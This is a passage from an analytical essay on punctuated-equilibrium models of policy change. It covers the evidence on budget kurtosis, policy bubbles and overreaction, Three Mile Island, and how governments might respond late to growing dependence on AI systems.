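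A long-delayed response can also come without any incident. Jones and Baumgartner discuss a model by John Padgett in which officials approve a budget increase only if the programme deserves it and the political climate allows it. Padgett multiplies the two probabilities, so while the climate rules out any increase, the probability of approval is zero however deserving the programme is. When the climate improves, deserving programmes suddenly get their increases. A change of government or an easing of the budget could have the same effect on AI policy, and the result might look just like a threshold being crossed.

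### A problem that grows faster each year

AI dependence might not grow at a constant rate. Suppose the new signal is 0.25 in year 1 and doubles every year, with λ at 0.1 and the other settings unchanged.

| Year | New signal | Total signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.65 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 3.49 |

The jump now comes in year 4. Over the previous three years the government dealt with only about 15 percent of the problem, even though its response more than doubled each year. Officials might reasonably have cited that growth as proof that they were taking the problem seriously.

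Responding to a fifth of the signal no longer prevents the jump, which still comes in year 4 and is only slightly smaller, at 3.25. The condition s/λ > C applies only when the yearly signal is constant. If the signal keeps doubling, the total cannot level off, and the new signal alone eventually exceeds any threshold. In this example, the new signal reaches 4 in year 5, and from then on the government responds in full every year regardless of friction.

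That would require responses of 4, 8 and then 16 in successive years. The model has no limit on what a government can do in one year, but real governments have to hire people, write rules and find money. So with rapid growth, a government could be unable to catch up by the time it is fully willing to act.

### Catching up and overshooting

As long as β is 1, a jump only makes up for what the government has left undone. In the example with constant growth, the signals over nine years total 4.5. When λ is 0.1, the government's eight small responses total 1.44 and the jump adds 3.06, which also makes 4.5. In the doubling example, the signals and the responses both total 3.75.

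Jones and Baumgartner describe what follows a delay as "overresponse". In Stimson's simulation with β at 1, that is true only relative to the latest signal: the response in year 9 is about six times that year's new signal. The response is late and abrupt but not excessive, because it equals the total signal.

The arithmetic assumes that a unit of response does as much good in year 9 as in year 1. If the problem becomes harder to reverse in the meantime, a response of 3.06 would be too small. A later response also could not undo the harm done while the government waited.

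An excessive response requires amplification as well as friction. If β were 1.5, the jump in year 9 would be 4.59, which is 1.53 more than a response proportionate to the total signal. But β is a crude way to represent amplification, because it enlarges the small yearly responses in the same proportion. Jones and Baumgartner have in mind bandwagons that would mainly enlarge the large responses, and they acknowledge that positive feedback may need a more complicated formula. Political competition, media coverage and other possible causes of amplification raise different questions from friction.

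Some evidence suggests that the two processes are distinct in practice. In *Why are policy agendas punctuated*, Walgrave and Vliegenthart studied parliamentary questions and media coverage in Belgium in the 1990s. They found that friction and cascades, a form of positive feedback, contributed independently to sudden shifts in the political agenda. They measured what politicians and journalists paid attention to, so their findings do not show that the policies that followed were excessive.

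Kurtosis cannot settle that question either, because it depends on the shape of a distribution and not on its scale. Multiplying every response by 1.5 leaves kurtosis unchanged, so a government that always overshoots by half could have budgets as punctuated as those of one that always catches up. Distinguishing the two would require an independent estimate of what the problem warranted.

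## How well the evidence supports the theory

Nobody can list every signal that reaches a government, so researchers cannot directly check whether its responses are proportionate to those signals. Jones and colleagues instead study how often policy changes of each size occur, just as geophysicists, who cannot observe the friction between the earth's plates, study how often earthquakes of each size occur. Jones and colleagues have one advantage over geophysicists, which is that they can rank political institutions in advance by how hard it is to get a decision from them.

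### American institutions ranked by friction

Jones and colleagues assembled 15 American data sets with 305,486 observations and ranked them by friction. They put the stock market lowest, because a trader can buy or sell without anybody's agreement, and elections just above it. News coverage, congressional hearings, specialist reporting on Congress, presidential executive orders, statutes and budgets followed in ascending order. For most of the policy series, they sorted the items into 19 or 20 topics, calculated each topic's year-to-year percentage change, and pooled the changes. They predicted that kurtosis would exceed 3, the value for a normal curve, in every data set and would rise with friction.

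| Group | Kurtosis of the main series | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | House elections 3.7; Senate elections 4.5; presidential elections 5.9; stock market 7.6; New York Times stories 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Policy processes | Executive orders 9.8; Congressional Quarterly stories 23.5; statutes 23.8; Senate hearings 28.4; House hearings 29.3 | 22.8 |
| Budgets | Federal spending since 1800, 59.6; spending authority since 1947, 85.3 | 72.4 |

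The group averages rise as predicted, but the order within the groups is often wrong. For example, statutes scored lower than hearings, although passing a statute is much harder than getting a hearing. Jones and colleagues also expected House elections to be the most punctuated and presidential elections the least, but the kurtosis scores were in the reverse order.

A few extreme values can dominate kurtosis, so they also fitted curves to each whole distribution. A double exponential curve was the best fit for every series except the budgets. On such a curve, the number of changes above a given size falls by the same proportion with each equal increase in that size. The slopes for increases put both the policy series and the elections in exactly the predicted order, and statutes had the longest tail of the policy series.

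The slope is weaker support than it looks because it reflects the size of a typical change rather than how punctuated the series is. A double exponential curve with equally steep sides has a kurtosis of 6 whether its typical change is 5 percent or 50 percent.

Small numbers may also explain part of the ordering. The data contain about 37 New York Times stories per topic per year, but only about 18 statutes and three or four executive orders. If a president issues one executive order on a topic one year and three the next, the count rises by 200 percent, even without friction. The three series with the fewest items per topic (executive orders, Congressional Quarterly stories and statutes) also have the longest tails.

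Budgets came closer to a power law, in which very large changes are far more common than on a normal curve. For increases in spending authority, doubling the size of the increase roughly halves the number of cases that exceed it. On a normal curve, going from two standard deviations to four reduces the number by a factor of about 700. But an exponential curve fitted the increases almost as well, and fitted the cuts slightly better. Jones and colleagues also found that governments expand spending in larger jumps than they cut it, and they suspect this is partly because groups affected by a cut can slow it.

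### Denmark, Belgium and other countries' budgets

To find out whether the pattern was peculiar to the United States, Baumgartner and colleagues compared 13 American series with seven from Denmark, which has a single chamber and strong parties, and 12 from Belgium, a federation with two chambers. They tested two hypotheses. The general punctuation hypothesis holds that changes in the output of any institution dealing with complex problems will have a higher kurtosis than a normal curve. The progressive friction hypothesis holds that kurtosis will rise from inputs to policy processes to budgets.

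They preferred a variant called L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to single outliers. It is about 0.12 for a normal distribution and cannot exceed 1. The table shows the average of their published values for each group. These averages use 0.25 for one Danish figure printed as .025, on the assumption that it is a misprint.

| Average L-kurtosis | United States | Denmark | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
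| Inputs | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Policy processes | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Budgets | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

All 32 series are more punctuated than a normal curve, although Belgian elections, at 0.14, barely are. The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker. Budgets are clearly the most punctuated category in all three countries, but policy processes are only slightly more punctuated than inputs in Denmark and Belgium, and no more so in the United States. Ordinary kurtosis does rise from about 12 for American inputs to 29 for American policy processes, but part of that increase comes from bills introduced in the Senate, which Baumgartner and colleagues call an anomaly.

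They argue that all the institutions in a country face the same society, so any difference between them must come from their design. But the series also measure different things. Budgets are sums of money, while most of the others are counts of items, and the American budget data have 62 categories, compared with 19 for statutes. These differences could explain some of the gap between budgets and the other series.

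The budget result itself has held up widely. Baumgartner and colleagues report that a companion study, also from 2009, found a power law in the national budgets of all seven countries it examined, and in the budgets of Danish local governments and American states. An analysis of French spending since 1820 found nearly as strong a pattern without the periods of war and foreign occupation, so wars cannot be the main cause. Changes of government don't seem to be the main cause either. In Britain, only six of the 27 largest shifts in the priorities set out in the Queen's Speech came in a new government's first year. In Policy Studies Journal (2023), Jeroen Joly and Friederike Richter report the same shape in troop deployments, foreign aid and international trade.

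### What a high kurtosis can show

High kurtosis is good evidence against simple incrementalism, but much weaker evidence that officials neglect a problem, fall behind and then rush to catch up.

Kurtosis does not depend on the order of the yearly changes in a budget. Shuffling them at random might remove the quiet decade before a big increase, but the kurtosis would be identical. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that extreme changes could come in clusters, which would suggest general instability. They say they found little clustering when they inspected the data, but they did not do the case studies needed to be sure.

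Pooling causes a separate problem. Suppose the yearly changes in each of ten programmes follow a normal curve, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points for nine of them and 10 for the tenth. None of the programmes is punctuated, yet their pooled changes have a kurtosis of about 16. A researcher who saw only the pooled figures would find many tiny changes and a few enormous ones, and might conclude that each programme alternates between long stable periods and sudden large changes.

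Baumgartner and colleagues' benchmark assumes that changes in the severity of social problems would follow a normal curve if anyone could measure them all. They base this on the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to sums and averages, and does not make a pooled collection of very different problems normal. They correctly reply that their comparisons between stages of policymaking do not need the assumption, but the claim that any kurtosis above 3 shows a disproportionate response does need it. Stock prices and elections pass the same test without any vetoes, so passing it is little evidence about governments in particular.

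*Systemic Dynamics of Policy Change* (Fernández-i-Marín, Hurka and colleagues, 2022) adds a statistical objection. Researchers often read high kurtosis as a sign of both great stability and great upheaval, but kurtosis measures only the tails of a distribution, not how many changes are close to zero. The usual comparisons also lack estimates of uncertainty. The paper proposes estimating the variance, which indicates how incremental ordinary policymaking is, separately from the degrees of freedom, a parameter that controls how thick the tails are.

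They also question whether researchers count the right things. A government can legalise same-sex marriage at almost no cost, so the change would barely show up in its budget. A tally of hearings shows what politicians discussed but not what they decided.

### Friction or imitation

Even where abrupt change is real, accumulated error may not be the cause. Jones and colleagues warned in 2003 that bandwagons and fads produce the same thick tails as friction, and that their method is poor at ruling out rival causes. Walgrave and Vliegenthart give the example of a spectacular traffic accident. Policymakers might check the accident statistics and realise that their safety policy is out of date, in which case their new attention would correct past neglect. Or one member of parliament might ask about road safety and others might follow, simply because they take the first question as a sign that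 something important is happening. Attention can then surge even if the government had responded sensibly to every earlier accident.

Walgrave and Vliegenthart expect friction where people need each other's consent, and imitation where they act independently, compete and can easily watch one another. To separate the two, they used 10,555 Belgian parliamentary questions and about 180,000 news items. They first calculated the L-kurtosis of each party's or news outlet's attention to each issue, which avoids mixing calm and volatile issues. They then used regressions to remove whatever friction or imitation could predict, and measured how punctuated the remainder was.

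The researchers represented friction with an outlet's or party's own earlier changes in attention and the time since its last big jump. They represented imitation with earlier changes in its rivals' attention.

| Average L-kurtosis | Parliament | News media |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.757 | 0.606 |
| After removing imitation | 0.636 | 0.559 |
| After removing friction | 0.450 | 0.463 |
| After removing both | 0.446 | 0.443 |

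Friction appears to matter more in both settings, and imitation adds almost nothing in parliament once friction is accounted for. However, the counter used to measure friction returns to zero whenever attention jumps by more than two standard deviations, so it partly depends on the jumps it is supposed to explain. This may exaggerate the role of friction. Walgrave and Vliegenthart also admit that rivals who seem to copy each other may only be hearing the same news at different times.

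The original figure for parliament is probably inflated too. The questions were spread over 279 combinations of party and issue and 237 weeks, so on average a party asked about a given issue once in six weeks. A series that consists mostly of zeros will look punctuated regardless of what politicians are thinking. Together, the two explanations still left about half of parliament's excess over a normal curve and about two thirds of the media's unexplained. Walgrave and Vliegenthart suggest that ordinary limits on human attention may account for some of the remainder.

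In the friction model, a government that does enough about a problem each year avoids a large policy jump. But if imitation causes the jumps instead, a government could keep up with the problem and still change policy abruptly when everyone starts talking about it.

### The public, recessions and a pandemic

The ranking of institutions by friction assumes that cognitive limits are about the same everywhere, so that differences in kurtosis come from rules and procedures. Yildirim (2022), in *Stability and change in the public's policy agenda*, tested this using nearly a million Americans' answers from 1939 to 2015 about what the most important problem was. The public has no committees or vetoes, so its priorities should have shifted relatively smoothly. Instead, Yildirim found more severe and more frequent punctuations than in institutional agendas.

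This evidence fits the theory's idea that scarce attention alone can produce sudden shifts. But it also implies that institutions may sometimes smooth out the public's swings, which is hard to reconcile with the theory's claim that punctuation rises steadily from inputs to outputs. The survey question may exaggerate the contrast, because respondents name only the most important problem, so a worry they always rank second hardly shows up.

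Fernández-i-Marín and colleagues studied what happens when a crisis takes up leaders' attention, using social, environmental and moral policy in 13 European countries from 1980. They defined an economic crisis as a full year of falling output, which gave them 45 cases. They measured how much of the available policy space a government had filled, rather than money or attention. For example, if carbon monoxide came only from cars and factories, and the only tools were taxes and emission limits, there would be four combinations, and a government that used two of them would score 0.5. French social policy grew from about 12 percent of its policy space in 1980 to 16.5 percent in 2005. The measure doesn't capture how strict or generous a policy is, so doubling an existing tax would not change the score.

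During crises, policy in fields remote from the economy, such as abortion and euthanasia, became more incremental, and punctuations became less likely, but those that did occur tended to be particularly extreme. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's account of attention rather well, since a recession that occupies leaders leaves other fields to their specialists, but it contradicts the common belief that crises disrupt policy in general. *Policymaking in times of crisis* (Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont, 2025), an introduction to 14 new studies, describes similar evidence from an analysis of British secondary legislation from 1987 to 2022. Output fell steeply in nearly every policy field after the 2015 change of government and the Brexit crisis that followed. An unrelated crisis could therefore delay government action on a slow-moving problem.

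Another of the 14 studies tested friction directly. Jones (2017) had predicted that national budgets would become more punctuated as countries became more federal. Saahir Shafi and Daniel Mallinson examined responses to COVID-19 in 80 countries and found that policymaking was about equally punctuated regardless of whether a country was federal or how many parties it had. Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont suggest that the urgency of the pandemic overrode the usual obstacles. This is reasonable, since a strong enough signal would cross any threshold. But if they are right, we cannot learn from the pandemic whether friction delays responses to problems that never become as urgent.

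Recent American evidence is mixed. *Measuring the stasis* (2024) reports that budget changes became increasingly punctuated between 1948 and 2020, while the passage of public laws became less so. The article attributes both trends to political polarisation and argues that Congress now passes fewer but higher-stakes laws. This may well be right, since a count of laws treats one that reorganises an industry the same as a minor amendment. But if more friction can make punctuation rise in budgets and fall in lawmaking, punctuation is not a dependable test of friction.

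### Information in democracies and autocracies

Autocratic leaders face fewer vetoes than democratic ones but often hear less about what is going wrong. If vetoes were the main cause of punctuation, autocracies should adjust policy more smoothly than democracies. Shafi and Mallinson write in *Evaluating Punctuated Equilibrium Dynamics within a Crisis Context* that researchers have found more large shifts in the few autocracies studied, and attribute this to press censorship and limits on opposition.

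The evidence is thin. In a Policy Studies Journal review of 88 Chinese-language articles, Annemieke van den Dool and Jialin Li confirm that policymaking in China is punctuated but find only limited evidence that the punctuations are more intense than in democracies. Most of the articles are qualitative, and they tend to define the theory's main concepts loosely.

Jones, Epp and Baumgartner, in *Democracy, Authoritarianism, and Policy Punctuations*, name four conditions that seem to make policy more punctuated: friction from rules and norms, weak incentives to address problems, centralised policymaking, and too few independent channels of information. Many of these occur together, so it is hard to tell which one makes policy more punctuated. A closed regime, for example, may have few formal vetoes but still have weak incentives, centralised policymaking and too few independent channels of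 information.

E. J. Fagan's *Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* linked disasters in seventy countries to vetoes and poor information, without using kurtosis. Fagan reasoned that if errors accumulate, some will end in policy disasters, meaning avoidable, unintended and extremely bad outcomes, and predicted that poor information would matter more than vetoes. The 2021 version, which preceded publication in Policy Studies Journal, also distinguished disasters caused by negligence from those caused by mistakes.

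A financial crisis that regulators failed to foresee supports the claim that neglect is harmful, but it does not show whether the government then overcorrected. Fagan's result is therefore the best evidence among these tests of the harm that accumulated error can do, although it does not measure the accumulation itself.

### Verdicts on late, abrupt and badly calibrated responses

The claim that policy changes abruptly has the strongest support, particularly for public spending. Few findings in the study of public policy have held in so many countries and periods. The support is weaker for laws, which were no more punctuated than several earlier steps in policymaking in the American and Belgian data. A government worried about AI dependence could act largely through rules, and the budget results are only a rough guide to how rules would develop.

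Pooled data on policy changes cannot show whether governments respond late, because they do not record when signals of a problem arrived. Case histories do record this, and the decade without reform of Social Security and the years of warnings about corporate auditing are convincing examples of delay. But researchers tend to pick cases that ended in a dramatic change. They are unlikely to study a problem that officials dealt with early through a routine amendment or ignored without harm. The cases therefore show that long delays happen, but not how common they are. Tracking a problem and the attention it gets over many years would be a better test.

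The evidence that responses are badly calibrated is weaker still. Walgrave and Vliegenthart argue that the rush to catch up causes numerous new mistakes, but they did not count them. Judging calibration requires an estimate of what response a problem warranted, and none of the kurtosis studies provides one. The pandemic study suggests that the abruptness of policy changes is not a reliable guide to their quality. Federal countries changed their policies in much the same pattern as other countries but had significantly higher mortality, which Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont attribute to difficulties in carrying out the policies.

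## When a late response becomes an overreaction

In the friction model, a government that has fallen behind catches up with one large change. It overreacts only if something pushes the change beyond what is needed to correct the accumulated error. Jones and Baumgartner's main candidate for this is positive feedback, in which each person who supports a change makes others more likely to support it.

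### How positive feedback enlarges a response

Baumgartner and Jones begin *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* with how busy policymakers choose what to work on. Policymakers consider how much they would gain from a change and how likely it is to succeed, so they leave hopeless causes alone. The gain rarely changes quickly, but the chance of success can change overnight because it depends on what others are about to do. After a school shooting, a legislator who has always favoured gun control and thinks the problem is no worse than before may start drafting a bill simply because allies now seem ready to help.

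Each newcomer then makes the next more likely to join. Baumgartner and Jones draw on the work of Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter, who studied situations in which people act once enough others have. Suppose ten committee members would each support a new law once a certain number of colleagues do. The first needs nobody, the second needs one colleague, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first member's support brings in the second, and soon all ten are in favour. If the second member had needed two colleagues, support would have stopped at the first. A tiny difference between two committees can therefore decide whether a law gets unanimous support or almost none, so the size of the majority is weak evidence of how serious the problem is.

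Alarm about a problem can spread faster than willingness to act on it. Moshe Maor (2020), in *A social network perspective on the interaction between policy bubbles*, notes that a slogan may need only one contact to spread, while people usually want encouragement from several others before they do something demanding or risky. Maor also cites a study of messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, in which each additional moral-emotional word increased a message's spread by 20 percent.

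Opponents normally limit a bandwagon by mobilising against it, but after a shock they may keep quiet. Baumgartner and Jones were struck by how strongly the 1999 high school shootings in Littleton, Colorado, mobilised one side of the gun debate while demobilising the other. Rivals may even compete to do more. In a study of crime as a political issue in Britain from 1960 to 2010, Jennings and colleagues (2017) concluded that the moral panic after the murder of the toddler James Bulger in 1993 helped escalate both rhetoric and action, with Labour and Conservative politicians leading the way. When both main parties promise more, few people with influence will ask whether a measure is worth its cost.

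Supporters try to enact as much as they can before a surge of attention ends. The quickest option is a proposal that somebody has already written. It may be a good plan that specialists have refined for years or one designed for a different problem, and officials in a hurry have little time to find out which. According to Baumgartner and Jones, the institutions that officials create at such times usually have a mandate for only one part of a complex problem.

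Delay may make the excess larger, depending on what determines the size of the bandwagon effect. In the earlier example of an AI system that fails for a week, the total signal was 3.1, most of it accumulated error. If a bandwagon enlarges the response by half, the response is 4.65, which is 1.55 too much. If the government had acted when the total was 1.5, the excess would have been 0.75. But the bandwagon might instead depend on how shocking the failure is, and add 1.55 regardless of what the government had done before. In that case, a government with no accumulated error would face a failure that warranted a response of 0.6 and respond with 2.15, more than three times as much.

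### Maor's policy bubbles

Maor (2012) defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes costs on society without producing benefits that offset them. Underreaction is a slow or insufficient response to a growing risk or opportunity, or no response at all. Maor counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones, so a safety rule that saves many lives but strikes most people as pointless could be an overreaction in public perception even if its objective benefits exceed its costs.

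A policy bubble is an overreaction that persists. Maor's first article on the subject, *Policy Bubbles* (2014), attributes the persistence to positive feedback, particularly herding, and describes how bubbles form, grow and burst. In the same year, Jones and colleagues defined a bubble more narrowly, as government investment in a policy instrument beyond what it is worth for achieving its goal. They gave American crime policy and the contracting-out and privatisation of public services as likely examples.

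Maor's *Towards a theory of policy bubbles* (2025) adds a "lock-in" stage, a long conflict between people who promote an accurate image of the policy and people who promote a distorted one. In democracies, supporters can protect the policy through several forms of capture, including control of information. A plausible example would be an inspection agency that became the only source of figures on the danger it inspects for.

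Researchers have found policy bubbles hard to demonstrate. Maor wrote in 2020 that no empirical study had systematically identified them or developed a reliable way to measure them, and the 2025 article is still presented as groundwork for a theory. Maor's collected essays include case studies of NATO expansion and American crime policy, according to The Living Library's *Policy Bubbles*. Researchers can use such cases to show how people defend a policy, but not to determine how much of it was worthwhile.

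The comparison with finance can also mislead. Baumgartner (2015) points out in *Policy Competition and Friction* that financial bubbles eventually burst, whereas a lopsided policy can last indefinitely. For example, airlines organise to influence the rules that concern them and passengers mostly do not, and nothing about this imbalance makes it temporary. Policy that does too little or too much will not necessarily correct itself.

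Governments sometimes overshoot on purpose. During a bank run, a government might guarantee deposits at every bank, including the sound ones, because a guarantee limited to weak banks would reveal which banks were weak. If the promise calms people, the government may never have to pay. Deterrence can also justify a response that looks excessive. Suppose an offence does 1,000 dollars of harm and inspectors catch one offender in ten. A fine of 10,000 dollars is ten times the harm, but it makes the average penalty per offence equal to the harm.

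A late response is an overreaction only if its total costs exceed its total benefits, and those benefits include calming fear or preventing offences. Power to Persuade's *The lifecycle of policy bubbles* likewise warns that bubbles are not always harmful. Still, a government can easily claim afterwards that an error was deliberate. The claim is more credible if officials said in advance what effect they wanted and when they would withdraw the measure.

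### How to measure an overreaction

The earlier example of the benefits agency shows why the choice of definition matters. By the end of year eight, the agency had hired 24 backup staff, eight more than it needed. Suppose each costs $50,000 a year, and that each of the first 16 prevents $100,000 of expected losses while each of the other eight prevents $10,000.

| | Annual cost | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
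|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 staff | $800,000 | $1,600,000 | $800,000 |
| Other 8 staff | $400,000 | $80,000 | −$320,000 |
| All 24 staff | $1,200,000 | $1,680,000 | $480,000 |

The programme as a whole is worth its cost, so it is not an overreaction if Maor's definition applies to the whole policy. Yet the agency would be better off without the last eight people, so it has overinvested in Jones and colleagues' sense. Since a late response often combines overdue measures with excessive ones, it makes more sense to judge each part separately.

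A simpler method is to compare a government's effort with the severity of the problem over time. Power to Persuade gives the example of spending that rises in response to public demand while the problem gets smaller. But the problem may be shrinking because the spending works, or the government may still be making up for years of neglect. This pattern is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof of an overreaction.

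Even perfect data would not settle disagreements about values. Baumgartner asks whether the lack of gun control in the United States is too little policy, too much, or a stable balance. People who prioritize the right to bear arms will answer differently from those who prioritize preventing shootings. One person might see a requirement to keep trained staff alongside an AI system as waste, while another sees it as necessary to keep public services under human control. An analyst can at least calculate the warranted response under several sets of values, and call a policy excessive only if it exceeds every one of those responses.

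### Nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a cooling failure, further equipment faults and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area.

Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor at Three Mile Island, had warnings before the accident there. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. A few months later, one of the company's engineers warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the core, and asked for new instructions to operators. The company had still not sent them when a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the operators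 made much the same mistake.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under the mathematician John Kemeny. Its report led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to change operator training, emergency planning and control room design. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and compare their performance. Better training was overdue, given what had happened at Davis-Besse.

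It is harder to say how much of the rest was excessive. In an article on how far the accident explains the industry's troubles, Jonathan Koomey and Nate Hultman (2011) write that some tightening was certainly justified and that regulators may have gone too far in some cases. They also mention a suggestion that regulators began to enforce older rules more strictly. If those rules were sound, some of the added cost was necessary for safe nuclear power, and the industry had previously avoided it.

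Critics often treat the decline of American nuclear power as proof of overreaction. But the decline had started before the accident:

- Utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.
- About 40 percent of all the cancellations came before 1979. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, give the same share for the period from 1960 to 2010.
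- Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 percent a year to about 3 percent after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35 percent.
- Interest rates approached 20 percent around the time of the accident, which made any plant that took years to build much more expensive to finance.

Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Koomey and Hultman conclude that other causes together mattered more than Three Mile Island for the prospects of new orders. Their evidence refutes the claim that the accident started the decline. It is less conclusive about whether the accident made the decline worse, because 60 percent of the cancellations came in 1979 or later, and nobody can observe how many would have happened anyway.

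Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, arguing that the accident turned the public against nuclear power, halted the growth of the reactor fleet and held back innovation. They estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide. These figures show that a safety policy can cause harm through whatever people use instead. They do not measure the harm caused by the accident or the regulations, because an industry with too much capacity and hardly any new orders was unlikely to replace fossil fuels on that scale.

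The strongest indication that regulation raised costs comes from plants already under construction. Among reactors started between 1966 and 1972, the fastest in each year took around five years to build. The shortest construction time rose substantially for reactors started in 1973 and peaked for those started in 1974. Koomey and Hultman suggest that these plants may have been far enough along in 1979 and 1980 for new requirements to cause serious disruption, while later ones were easier to modify. They call the pattern only suggestive because falling demand also gave utilities a reason to build more slowly. Builders had also made themselves vulnerable by starting many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

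Three Mile Island is therefore a good example of a late response to known problems, but not of an overreaction that destroyed an industry. Parts of the response may well have cost more than they were worth, but we can't tell which parts, or how much more, from the number of reactors the country stopped building.

### Whether AI incidents would wake governments up

Some people who work on AI policy hope for a "warning shot", an incident that makes a much larger danger believable without being a catastrophe itself. Politicians may dismiss extreme risks from AI as science fiction until they see something happen. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a "policy window" opens when a pressing problem, a workable solution and a favourable political climate coincide. An incident can make the problem pressing and the climate more favourable, and people with a workable solution can then get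 it adopted.

Anton Leicht disputes this in *Against Wake-Up Calls*. Suitable incidents may never come, because safeguards could stop amateurs but not a few determined groups, so that the first visible harm is enormous. Near misses seldom make national headlines. Economic effects may also be too gradual to shock anybody, with slightly fewer jobs for each new group of graduates.

Officials could also miss AI's role in an incident. A cyberattack that relied on AI may look like the work of unusually skilled criminals, and governments might respond with stronger firewalls and ignore the AI models. Investigators might not discover AI's role until the public had lost interest. Leicht therefore wants better ways to quickly identify when AI has contributed to harm.

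An incident might also lead to the wrong policy. Leicht's example is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France worked harder on as Germany grew more threatening in the 1930s. German forces bypassed them in 1940. A faked video that disrupts an election could similarly commit governments to rules on faked media while larger problems go unaddressed. Leicht expects the first shock to matter most, because parties will have taken positions and passed laws before the next one.

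The history of nuclear accidents gives some reason to doubt this last point, because the response to one shock can leave behind something useful for the next. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but the inspection body that the industry set up in response became the model for an international association of nuclear operators after the Chernobyl explosion in 1986.

Past shocks also suggest which conditions help governments cooperate. Radioactive fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders and clearly came from a Soviet reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had technical experts and legal staff, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Within five months, governments had agreed on two conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after them. With COVID-19, countries had the World Health Organization but disagreed about how the virus emerged, and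 rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. Negotiators needed more than three years to produce the pandemic agreement of 2025, which has no direct enforcement and does not include the United States. Governments also found it easier to agree on protecting the ozone layer because substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were available.

Existing institutions, clear attribution and available solutions therefore seem to help, but they are not enough. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, an equally clear source and the same international agency to respond to it, yet it led only to a non-binding action plan. These few famous cases of international cooperation may also be a poor guide to domestic law, and they concern whether governments act at all rather than whether they choose a proportionate measure.

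An outage would be the obvious warning shot for AI dependence. It might be easier to attribute than a cyberattack, since everyone would know which system had stopped. Officials could still misunderstand the problem if they asked only why the system failed and not why nobody could do the work without it.

### What makes a response crude

A response of any size can be well or poorly designed, depending largely on how closely its scope matches the problem. Baumgartner observes that small corrections affecting few people can be harder to enact than policies affecting millions, because leaders always have something more important to do. Reformers therefore have a reason to ask for a sweeping law when they finally get leaders' attention. For example, a rule that every office must be able to work without AI would treat the correspondence office described earlier, which could already do so, the same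 as the payroll team, which could not. A rule based on withdrawal cost would put most of the burden on the payroll team.

Speed causes trouble mainly when officials have not prepared. Governments could agree on the Chernobyl conventions quickly because an expert agency was ready to draft them. But new safety requirements are especially costly when a reactor is half built. Organisations that have dismissed staff and cancelled older software would face a similar problem if a government suddenly required them to have a fallback. They would need time to train people, and if the deadline were too short for that, they would produce paperwork instead of working backups.

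A crude response also lacks a way to revise or end it. Holyoke, Henig and colleagues (2009), in *Policy dynamics and the evolution of state charter school laws*, describe three things that can happen after a punctuation. The interests that lost may restore the old policy, the new beneficiaries may lock in the new one, or lawmakers may learn from experience and adjust it. A scheduled review makes adjustment more likely if somebody collects the evidence it needs. Otherwise, correction may have to wait for a change in the political climate, which can endanger useful measures as well as wasteful ones. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts how regulation and enforcement increased after the accident and how a Republican Congress targeted them in the 1990s.

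The most serious flaw is to address the incident but not the growing dependence behind it. After a long outage, a government might require the supplier to make its AI system more reliable. That would prevent some outages, and it might be worth doing. But staff would have even fewer occasions to work without the system, and managers would have less reason to pay for backups. The next failure could come later but do more damage.

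## How fast AI dependence is growing and what it does to the cost of acting

Most figures on AI in the economy measure who uses it. Fewer measure how much work people hand over to it, and fewer still measure what they could no longer do without it. The difficulty of withdrawing AI matters most to the friction model, because a government has to overcome it to restrict or replace an AI system. Jones and Baumgartner's model keeps the threshold for acting constant, so it cannot show what happens when delay makes action harder.

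### How many firms and workers use AI

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked about AI in a survey it sends to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 3.7 percent at first to about 10 percent by late 2025. The latest figure is 25.0 percent, from a Goldman Sachs tracker cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

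Part of this rise comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", which could leave out a builder who used a chatbot to write emails. It then asked about any business function, and the share jumped to about 18 percent. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to change the wording again on October 19, 2026, from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence or SI". The 25.0 percent figure probably comes from the newest wording, which might affect how businesses answer.

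AI use also grew while the survey wording stayed the same. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, by Willison's calculation. The share for all businesses was between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

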